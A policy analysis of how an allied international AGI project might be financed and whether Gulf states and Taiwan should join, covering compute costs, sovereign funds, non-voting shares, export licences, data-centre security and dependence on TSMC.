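Anthropic could not hand this money over, because it has promised to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing showed $417 billion in future leases alone. But if the project hired Anthropic to develop AGI, the project could take over some of those leases, and then part of its trillion dollars would cover spending that companies already plan.

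### How much progress the money would buy

The trillion-dollar figure comes from extrapolating past growth in compute, and recent evidence suggests that a single training run can cost far less. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that recent gains in what models can do have come mostly from algorithmic progress. Most of that year's Claude models took under 10^26 operations to train, and backslashN pointed out that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives one of Kaplan's examples, in which three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

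A training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours, and the total follows if each chip-hour costs $2. A run fifteen times larger, about what Vladimir Nesov guessed for Anthropic's next model, would cost around $2 billion. MacAskill's trillion dollars is presumably the cost of building a cluster, which the project could use for many runs, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they make it doubtful that one run must cost anything like a trillion dollars.

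In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI researcher Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. A training run of 10^26 operations would account for about 1.4 percent of that, and the rest pays for experiments, other training and answering customers' requests. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by testing many ideas, and the tests need chips.

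*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) uses a simple model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling compute alone makes progress about 37 percent faster. If the project lost the whole $230 billion from later buyers and cut its research compute by 23 percent, progress with the same researchers would be about 11 percent slower, and three years of work would take four and a half months longer.

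In a close race, four and a half months could be decisive. A lead in compute is also more secure than a lead in algorithms, because compute is harder to steal. The project would therefore have good reason to want the $230 billion, even if Kaplan is right about algorithms. But the delay would come from having less money, so foreign states should get credit for preventing it only if nobody else would pay.

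### Borrowing, risk and speed

Some people in the industry think money is short. The Information, introducing a panel of three cloud-computing executives, called capital the primary bottleneck in building AI infrastructure. It cited an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. The total could approach $7 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so an allied project would need only part of this sum.

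Amodei once held a similar view about his own company, Anthropic. In a July 2025 message to staff, which Wired published, he wrote that the Middle East easily had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. Sixteen months later, Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in one week.

Companies have also borrowed against future income. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and it covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt up to a limit. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent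 interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 percent, partly because those lenders are also repaid last.

With similar loans for five data centres, lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a plan Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. By May 2026, that revenue had passed $47 billion. The US government could guarantee an allied project's debt in the same way, and lenders would trust its guarantee more than Broadcom's.

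This kind of finance works best when investors are optimistic. If demand for AI collapsed, the suppliers that gave the guarantees would lose sales just as they had to pay claims, and private lenders might all withdraw at once. Sovereign funds have no depositors to repay and can invest through a crash. They can also commit in weeks, while Congress may take months. If the project failed, they would share the loss.

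These seem like the best reasons to want foreign state money, but the project would not have to grant votes in return. In November 2007, when Citigroup badly needed capital, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority paid $7.5 billion for securities that would convert into at most 4.9 percent of the bank, and agreed to have no board seat and no role in management. If Citigroup could get those terms during a financial crisis, a project backed by the US government probably could too.

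### What state funds already own

Foreign state funds hold stakes in all the American AI companies that might do the project's work, except perhaps the smallest. Abu Dhabi's MGX co-led a $30 billion round in Anthropic, joined a later $65 billion round, and bought more shares when the company went public (Varghese 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). MGX also co-led a $122 billion round in OpenAI and joined a $20 billion round in xAI. Singapore's GIC led the $30 billion Anthropic round, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. GIC was also one of the leaders of the $65 billion round, and Temasek, another Singaporean state fund, was a significant investor, according to the announcement published by GIC (2026). Qatar's fund invested in that round too (Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*).

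MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic after the first day of trading, when the company was worth just under $1.8 trillion (CNA, *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO*, 2026). MGX's stake must therefore be more than 1 percent. In MacAskill's project, a government with that much equity would have votes and a seat on the board.

At Anthropic, the same stake brings very little power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the co-founders a special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote. That vote elects three of the seven directors, and an independent trust elects the other four. Even if every other outside shareholder sided with MGX, they could not elect any directors. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the board.

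An investor without votes can still have influence, because a company that hopes for more money has a reason to keep the investor happy. Amodei raised this concern in his 2025 message, and he planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without concessions, then refuse if investors asked for them. An allied project could protect itself better by getting binding commitments for all the money at the start, so no fund could threaten to skip the next payment.

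Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, also raises a moral objection, asking how Anthropic can want to keep AI away from repressive regimes when Abu Dhabi owns part of the company. Making the shares non-voting does not answer this, because dividends would still enrich the regime. A $20 billion gain changes little about what a government can do if its fund already manages hundreds of billions. But the profits from AGI might be much larger, which is a reason for the project to limit the share of them that an autocracy can buy.

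### Ways to take the money without granting membership

The simplest way to raise money from foreign states without giving them votes is to sell non-voting shares to their state funds. MacAskill already proposes offering these shares to companies, and since MGX and Temasek are legally companies, they might be able to buy on those terms without any change to his draft. Anthropic's non-voting shares, called Class N, carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares, but they generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. If the project copied this rule, a government could get votes by buying shares second-hand from a company. MacAskill does not say what would happen to the votes in such a sale, so the treaty should include a rule for it.

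Loans give lenders less influence over decisions, at a fixed cost. Borrowing $230 billion would cost about $13 billion a year at 5.75 percent, or almost $20 billion at 8.5 percent. In the deal with Broadcom's guarantee, the chips are the lenders' security. An allied project could not let a foreign government take its chips after a default, so it should offer a guarantee payable in cash instead.

A state could also pay in advance for access to finished models. The state would then be a customer with no claim on profits, but the project would not raise much this way. If Singapore paid for five years upfront, at $240 a year for each of its six million residents, the project would receive about $7 billion. The contract would have to let the project delay a model for safety reasons without owing damages, or early customers would add to the pressure to release the model.

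The United States already screens foreign investments based on the rights they give the investor. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, can review deals that give a foreign investor control of an American business. Since a 2018 law, it can also review smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology if the investor would get a board seat, nonpublic technical information or a say in important decisions. Passive stakes usually fall outside these rules, and investors from the other Five Eyes countries can qualify for lighter treatment. The government has also forced sales, including one in 2023, when it made a Saudi Aramco venture fund sell its shares in Rain AI, an American chip start-up.

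CFIUS might not automatically cover an allied project, since an organisation created by treaty may not count as an American business. The treaty would need its own version of the rule. CFIUS looks mainly at individual deals, but the treaty should also limit how much of the project's funding comes from any one state, because the project would find it hard to refuse a government that supplied a fifth of its budget.

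### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would replace state membership with shares that people and governments around the world can buy. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by the host government, probably the United States. Bostrom says this is close to how things already work, which he counts as an advantage because property rights have well-tested laws and courts behind them, while a new international organisation would have to be invented in a hurry. He says he does not have very high confidence in the proposal.

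The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Rival powers could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Bostrom hopes that a Chinese investor with a share of the profits would have less reason to resent the project or race against it. Governments could influence the company by voting as shareholders, by regulating AI products sold in their own countries and, as a last resort, by seizing data centres on their territory.

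Shares could carry different numbers of votes, which would let Qatar invest heavily with almost no say in decisions. In Bostrom's illustration, each Class A share has one vote, each Class B share ten and each Class C share a thousand. If 90 percent of the shares were Class A, 9 percent Class B and 1 percent Class C, a country that owned a fifth of the company entirely through Class A shares would have less than 2 percent of the votes.

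However, Bostrom suggests that the company might sell Class B and C shares only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Somebody would then have to decide which countries qualified, which is similar to deciding which countries should belong to the project. A limit of 20 percent per country would also be hard to enforce against a government that bought shares through intermediaries.

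The model depends even more on the American promise not to take over the company. The government would find that promise hardest to keep when AGI was close and officials thought it could decide a war. Congress broke Roosevelt's promise to Britain in 1946, when much of the danger had passed. American law would probably entitle foreign shareholders to compensation for nationalised shares, but this would give them no say over AGI. Under MacAskill's plan, the allies would at least have data centres, kill switches and parts of the key.

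Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he argues that a project owned by the United States alone would be even more unequal. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and 1 when one person has everything. World share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and a national project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans benefited equally. MacAskill's plan is more generous to poor countries in one respect, because they would receive part of the reserved tenth of the equity without paying for it. Under Bostrom's plan, they would get shares only if their governments, or charities acting for them, could afford to buy some.

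## The Gulf states: energy and data centres against security and repression

If the project can get Gulf money without giving Gulf states votes, the case for admitting the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia or Qatar must rest on electricity, land and quick permission to build. All three countries have plenty of gas and sunshine, and their rulers can approve a site without years of hearings. But by December 2026 they had built far less than they had announced, and Iranian attacks had damaged three data centres in the region.

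### Planned and finished capacity

Builders describe a data centre by the electricity it can use. One gigawatt is about what a large nuclear reactor produces.

The Emirates have the most advanced large project. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the work with American partners, including OpenAI and Oracle. In December 2026 a G42 subsidiary finished the two buildings that will provide the first 0.2 gigawatts and began commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that the same developer is about to deliver another 0.1 gigawatts in the emirate of Ajman.

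Saudi Arabia has announced more but is at an earlier stage. Its main AI company, Humain, belongs to the state's Public Investment Fund. Humain plans more than six gigawatts of data centre capacity and says it is on schedule despite the war with Iran, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). A contractor has won the infrastructure work for a six-gigawatt campus (MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026), but the building work under way is much smaller. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports work on the first 0.1 gigawatts of a planned 1.5 on the Red Sea coast. Humain already serves customers with AMD chips and hopes to add up to 0.25 gigawatts from 2027, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). In October it agreed to add 0.084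 gigawatts with Nvidia, more than half of it for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

Qatar started later. In December 2025 Qai, a company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, announced a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. At Jensen Huang's estimate of $50 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for 0.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity.

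The operating figures below cover all data centres, most of which do not run AI. The Emirati figure comes from Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026), which ranks the country first in the Gulf for data-centre capacity. The Saudi figure comes from a press release, IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), and may not be directly comparable.

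| State | Operating, all data centres | Largest AI plan | AI construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 0.48 GW | 5 GW | 0.2 GW finished, not yet operating |
| Saudi Arabia | Perhaps 0.47 GW | Over 6 GW | First 0.1 GW of a 1.5 GW site begun |
| Qatar | Less than 0.48 GW | About 0.4 GW, judging by the budget | Little so far |

These amounts are modest by American standards. Four American companies may spend $740 billion in 2026, which would pay for about 15 gigawatts at Huang's price. At that rate, they would spend the cost of the finished part of the Abu Dhabi campus in about five days, and the cost of the whole campus in about four months.

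### Cheap power and fast building

Gulf electricity is very cheap, but its price hardly matters to an AI project. In 2021 a Saudi solar project agreed to sell power for 1.04 US cents per kilowatt-hour, then a world-record low. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a price three cents lower would save about $260 million a year. If the site cost $50 billion and lasted five years, it would cost $10 billion a year before electricity, and the saving would be less than 3 percent of that.

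Speed is a better argument, because American developers can wait years for a grid connection. But the Gulf's record so far is ordinary. G42 and its partners broke ground in Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and took about 19 months to finish the first two buildings, though the war probably slowed them. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first buildings running about 15 months after construction began. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Saudi developer DataVolt hopes to build much faster at its $1 billion site there.

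The Emirates would also need a lot more electricity, because the campus at full size could use up to a quarter as much as the whole country does now (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The country has abundant gas, but it would still need turbines and power lines, which American developers are waiting for too.

### What Washington licenses

In November 2025 the US government cleared G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. G42 promised to run its chips inside its "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of security and compliance rules that US officials had approved. It also promised to match in the United States whatever it built at home (AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*). The wider US-Emirati partnership allows up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then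 let Washington watch its data centres*.

The Emirates then got much better terms than their neighbours. Since July 2026, under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups there can receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, with their subsidiaries

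Other state-owned companies do not qualify. The law firm Steptoe points out that MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor, gets only a favourable review of its licence applications. The permission for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or the Commerce Department approves them again. Saudi and Qatari buyers gained nothing from the July rule and still needed licences.

These terms may change again soon. The department finalised another AI export rule in November (Combs, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, 2026). Enforcement is also a weak point, since the head of the agency responsible has said it is short of staff (The Capitol Forum, *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm*, 2026).

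### G42 and Huawei

G42 is the best test of whether a Gulf company can give up its Chinese ties, because it had many and Washington pressed it hard. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother. The Biden administration considered the company a security risk because of its dealings with Chinese companies and government agencies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times, as Fortune (2023) reported.

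G42 removed its Huawei equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. The deal came with a binding security framework and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to The Jerusalem Post. Microsoft also got the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, welcomed the deal because it pushed Huawei out (Fortune (2024)).

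The most damaging report since then came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US agencies had learned in 2022, before the split, of G42 technology reaching Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye relayed that account, and a month later reported a US intelligence assessment that an Emirati base had hosted Chinese military personnel. A former senior US official told the outlet that he did not expect the Emirates to be loyal to the United States. Nobody has publicly shown that G42 passed American technology to China after 2024.

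American officials have asked for more ways to check compliance with export rules. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg of the State Department told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a system that would let US officials see whether anyone was using its computing clusters in breach of those rules. But in April the department said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42's executives have also held early talks about selling a majority stake to Americans, TNW writes, citing Bloomberg.

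An American licence is not independent proof that G42 is safe. At the February hearing, Democrats asked about a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun that had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, months before the chip approvals. Helberg rejected the idea that the purchase had won the Emirates anything, and nobody has made a finding of improper conduct, but the other governments in an allied project would still have good reason to vet G42 themselves.

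The diversion of chips from the Gulf to China matters less than it did, because the United States approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to Chinese buyers in six months (Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026)). It has not approved the transfer of frontier weights or algorithmic secrets, so a leak of either from a Gulf partner would still do great harm.

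### Theft and seizure

A host government controls the police, the power supply and the visas of everyone who works at a site. It could plant an employee, copy a drive during maintenance or send in troops. Recent AI chips can keep a model's weights encrypted while running it, which makes theft harder, but a government with months of physical access to the machines could try attacks that an ordinary hacker could not. American ownership of G42 would not solve this, because the buildings would still be in Abu Dhabi.

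The chips alone would be useful to a government that seized them. If each GB300 performs 10^15 useful operations a second during training, 35,000 of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 33 days. Most of 2026's Claude models needed fewer operations than that. Washington could stop sending spare parts and software updates, but the cluster would probably keep working for much longer than a month.

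The Emirati government would not know how to train a model that good. The project could therefore place computers in the Gulf with moderate risk if it kept its algorithmic secrets and unreleased models elsewhere. The Gulf sites could run models already on sale. Theft of those models would reduce revenue and make misuse easier, but it would not expose the next model.

### The attacks of 2026

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that showed a map of the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus and named it as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted. These details come from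 *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times.

Reuters' sources say Emirati officials have since been redesigning the project. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, with better protection, and the rest would probably go to several sites around the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and chambers inside mountains. G42 says the work is going as planned.

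Spreading the computers out would make them harder to destroy but less useful for training. A large training run works best when the chips are close together, and every extra site needs its own guards and vetted staff. Dispersal is less of a problem for serving customers, because a company can redirect requests when one site fails. The war therefore strengthens the case for using Gulf sites only to run finished models.

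Saudi Arabia could put more of its capacity on the Red Sea, much further from Iran, but that coast is within range of the Houthis in Yemen, who have fired missiles as far as Israel. Iran attacked the American base at Al Udeid in Qatar in June 2025, and Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha that September. President Trump then promised by executive order to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to American security, though a later president could withdraw the order.

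### What these governments do with surveillance

All three governments are autocracies, and their spying on critics is best documented in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Former American intelligence officers helped the Emirates hack the phones of activists and journalists in an operation called Project Raven. One target, the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor, has been in prison since 2017. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee connect Peng Xiao to an earlier messaging app that US intelligence identified as an Emirati spying tool. Dubai's police use a citywide network of cameras with facial recognition.

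Saudi Arabia has recruited spies inside an American technology company. According to US prosecutors, a Twitter employee looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts for Saudi officials in 2015 and then fled to the kingdom. A US court later convicted a second employee of acting as a Saudi agent. An AI project would have to expect similar attempts to steal its algorithmic secrets. The Saudi government appears to have wanted the Twitter data to identify online critics, whom Saudi courts punish severely. In 2023 a court sentenced a retired teacher, Muhammad al-Ghamdi, to death over posts and videos that had a tiny audience. An appeal reduced the sentence to 30 years in prison.

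Qatar watched its 2022 World Cup stadiums through about 15,000 cameras with facial recognition. There is less public evidence that it has used such tools against dissidents, perhaps partly because few people there criticise the government openly.

Keeping these states out of the project would not end the repression. They have their own AI companies, and anyone can download a model good enough to sort through intercepted messages. But a frontier model could do this better, which is a reason to sell these governments access without handing over the weights. The July rule does little to prevent such misuse. Its conditions mainly aim to keep technology from reaching third parties, and the rule also makes it easier to sell the Emirati government equipment whose export the United States restricts to prevent misuse by police.

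### The case for bringing them in

Supporters of inclusion can point to G42, which worked with Huawei in 2023 but by 2026 had replaced the Huawei equipment, accepted an American director and offered to let US officials monitor its clusters. If Washington had refused to deal with G42, the Emirates could have given Chinese companies the land, electricity and money that American companies now use. AI chips also become outdated within a few years, so a country that builds on American chips must keep buying new ones, which Washington can refuse to sell.

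The Emirates have also taken risks for the United States. Iran attacked Gulf states that hosted American forces, and the Commerce Department praised the Emirates' "key role" in the American campaign. Few of the states on MacAskill's list of founders have recently faced such consequences for supporting the United States. The Emirati government may feel that it has earned a say in the project, and it could look for other partners if it is refused.

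In August 2026 Saudi Arabia concluded a defence pact with Turkey and Pakistan. The pact does not by itself give anyone access to AI, but Pakistan gets most of its imported weapons from China, and the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system. A project that gave Saudi Arabia secrets would have to consider what the kingdom might owe Turkey and Pakistan in a crisis. Supporters of inclusion could answer that the pact shows how a state seeks other allies when it doubts American protection.

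The United States would also come to depend on the Gulf, which weakens the argument from dependence. Although Washington can stop chip shipments, the host government can cut the power to chips that have already arrived. American companies that had spent tens of billions of dollars in Abu Dhabi would lobby against any punishment that put their sites at risk. The US armed forces also use bases in all three countries.

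How much this matters depends on the share of computing in the Gulf. In Greenblatt's model of research progress, losing a tenth of research compute would slow progress by about 5 percent, while losing half would slow it by 27 percent. Under a limit of 7 percent per country, like the one in the Biden administration's abandoned chip rule, the host could slow research by about 3 percent, too little to give it much leverage over the project.

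G42's concessions also count against membership. G42 made them to get permissions that expire, and it is discussing American ownership because the next permission expires in April 2027. A member with permanent rights would have much less reason to make further concessions.

### Leases, licences and stakes

None of the three states offers anything that the project could get only by admitting it:

| What the project wants | Arrangement | Condition that matters most |
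|---|---|---|
| Sites and electricity | Lease | Only models already on sale, and a limit on the share of compute |
| Gulf companies that avoid Chinese suppliers | Licence that expires | Inspections before each renewal |
| A view inside those companies | Minority stake by an American firm | A board seat and audit rights |
| Money | Non-voting shares or loans | A limit for each state |
| Gulf customers | Sales contract | The seller runs the model and can cut off access |

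The Emirates are the strongest candidate for a lease because they have finished buildings and accepted the most monitoring. Saudi Arabia could have the same kind of lease once it accepts similar checks, but the Twitter case is a good reason to keep its officials away from the project's staff. Qatar is more useful as an investor.

A severe electricity shortage in the United States and the other member countries would be the best reason to reconsider Gulf membership. If the project needed two years to power its next training run at home but only one in Abu Dhabi, the delay might do more harm than the added risk of a leak. Even then, the project would need the site more than it needed an Emirati vote, and it should ask Canada and Scandinavia first.

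MacAskill's proposal lets governments that pay join by default. The founders should therefore agree, before they first sell equity, that Gulf governments and their investment funds may buy only non-voting shares, whether from the project or from another shareholder.

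## Taiwan: indispensable chips and a disputed status

Taiwan could offer an allied AI project chips, which are scarcer than the electricity the Gulf could supply. Its largest company, TSMC, makes chips to other companies' designs, including nearly all the processors that train and run frontier models. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has told investors that AI data centres are short of chips rather than power, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. But China claims Taiwan as its territory, and none of the nine states on MacAskill's list of founders recognises Taiwan as a country. Belfield would include Taiwan because the United States needs TSMC's chips. MacAskill would refuse it founding membership in the hope that China might join.

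### What depends on TSMC

TSMC had 72.5 percent of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives Samsung, in second place, 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent. These figures cover both old and new kinds of chip. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts TSMC's share of the market for the most advanced chips above 90 percent.

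Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity depends on which chips count as advanced. Manufacturers label each generation of their technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. According to Evertiq, Taiwan had nearly 80 percent of world capacity for 7-nanometre and newer chips in 2023, and 68 percent for 16-nanometre and newer. The highest estimates are the relevant ones for AI processors. TSMC makes the processors sold by Nvidia and AMD, as well as those Google and Amazon design for themselves.

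An AI processor also can't be used until it is joined to fast memory in a single unit, a step called advanced packaging. Akimitsu (2026) calculates in *Artificial Intelligence* that TSMC does close to 90 percent of this work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no current alternative at a comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work). But TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) reports that Intel, Amkor and SPIL, which is also Taiwanese, are getting the orders TSMC cannot handle. Intel and Samsung also sold 2-nanometre chips before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those were laptop and phone processors, however, and making large AI processors by the million is harder.

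Akimitsu argues that the danger in such a bottleneck is losing the input altogether, because even a steep price rise would add little to the cost of the finished product. This applies to an allied project, since it could outbid almost anyone for chips, but money would not help if shipments from Taiwan stopped.

### What has moved to Arizona

TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on 12 facilities in Arizona, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. President Trump put the total at $365 billion at a ceremony on 4 December 2026, and the company corrected him the same day (Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026)). The table combines the schedule in GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) with the equipment dates that Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*,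 gave in July:

| Arizona plant | Generation | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Building complete, equipment due from late 2026, volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and its successor | Equipment due in September 2027, volume production due by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | 2 nm and its successor | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
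| Fifth | Not announced | Construction began in December 2026, no production date |
| Advanced packaging | None | In early construction |

In 2025, TrendForce reported that TSMC was shipping chips made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. A blockade of the island would therefore have held up American-made AI processors as well.

The City of Phoenix says that Arizona will have around 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips once the announced plants are complete. TrendForce reported the same share in 2025, when the planned investment in Arizona was $100 billion smaller, so TSMC is presumably expanding about as fast in Taiwan. A new 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027, before the one in Arizona (TrendForce).

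### How long replacement would take

TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and reached volume production about four and a half years later. It now builds faster, but after completing the second building in 2025, it still needed about two years to install equipment and get the production line working. A plant begun today would therefore probably reach volume production in 2030, give or take a year.

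Replacing most of Taiwan's advanced capacity would take much longer, perhaps eight to ten years, or five or six if governments treated it as a wartime emergency. One reason is that ASML ships only about 50 of its most advanced lithography machines a year, according to *Dispersing the Fabs*, an analysis of TSMC's expansion. If Taiwan had 200 of them, replacing those would take ASML's entire output for four years. The figure of 200 is a guess, and both timelines assume that TSMC's engineers could keep working. Replacement would take longer if war trapped them in Taiwan.

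However, an AI project would not need all of Taiwan's output. A one-gigawatt data centre holds perhaps 450,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, each with two large pieces of silicon. TSMC gets about 50 good pieces from each wafer, so the site would need 18,000 wafers. TSMC originally planned to make 20,000 wafers a month at its first Arizona plant. At that rate, the plant could supply the silicon for the site in about a month if the US government gave the project all of its output, but Apple and the other customers who have booked that output would lose it.

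The chips would be a generation old, and limited packaging capacity would delay production until the Arizona plant opened or Intel and Amkor expanded. By about 2030 the project could probably manage without Taiwan, although the rest of the American economy could not. Before then, the project could keep running the chips it already had but would struggle to add more. If AI able to replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project predicts, Taiwan will still be irreplaceable during the most important period.

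### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese believe the island's chip industry protects it, because an attack would hurt China's economy and give the United States a strong reason to intervene. They call this the silicon shield. Vision of Humanity estimates that a Chinese blockade would shrink world output by 2.8 percent in the first year, China's by about 7 percent and Taiwan's by nearly 40 percent.

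The estimate suggests an attack would be expensive, but the expense might not deter Beijing. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and a leader who thought China was about to lose Taiwan permanently might accept a 7 percent loss. The American half of the argument seems stronger, because Washington knows what it would lose. According to TechSpot, US security officials have privately warned Apple, AMD and Qualcomm that even a blockade could cripple the American technology industry.

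An allied AI project could weaken the shield even if it treated Taiwan well. Export controls have kept TSMC's best AI processors out of China, though Washington has recently approved large sales of some Nvidia chips. If the project was pulling ahead using chips that China could not buy, stopping production in Taiwan would hurt the project more than it hurt Chinese AI companies. Beijing would have that motive to disrupt production whether Taiwan founded the project, supplied it or had no part in it, because the motive comes from the project's dependence on chips made in Taiwan.

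The shield also explains why the move to Arizona is so contentious in Taiwan. In January 2026, Taiwan and the United States agreed on a trade deal under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in American production, with another $250 billion in credit guarantees. The Hilltop (2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes the goal as supplying 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips from domestic production, a much easier target. Taiwan's government called a 40 percent shift of capacity impossible.

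Taiwan's opposition has accused the government of giving away the island's best protection, its chip industry. Ma Ying-jeou, a former president, called TSMC's 2025 expansion in Arizona a protection fee. The government replies that research and the newest processes will stay in Taiwan, and in late 2025 officials described a rule that plants abroad must remain two generations behind. If TSMC refused to build in Arizona, it would risk facing tariffs and losing the goodwill of the United States, which arms Taiwan, but each new plant there makes it a little easier for the United States to abandon Taiwan.

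### Would China join if Taiwan stayed out?

The strength of MacAskill's reason for refusing Taiwan founding membership depends on how likely China is to join. He assumes Washington would not accept China as a founder, so China would have to limit its own training runs and buy shares in a US-controlled organisation without a founder's rights over the weights and kill switches. In July 2026 China launched its own AI organisation instead. Beijing seems unlikely to accept MacAskill's terms unless it had already fallen too far behind to catch up, and in that case it might accept them whatever Taiwan's status.

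Suppose, using invented numbers, that China had a 5 percent chance of joining if Taiwan was not a founder and a 3 percent chance if it was. The gain MacAskill seeks by leaving Taiwan out would then be two percentage points. Even that might be worth a lot, since Chinese membership could end the race, but only if leaving Taiwan out did little harm.

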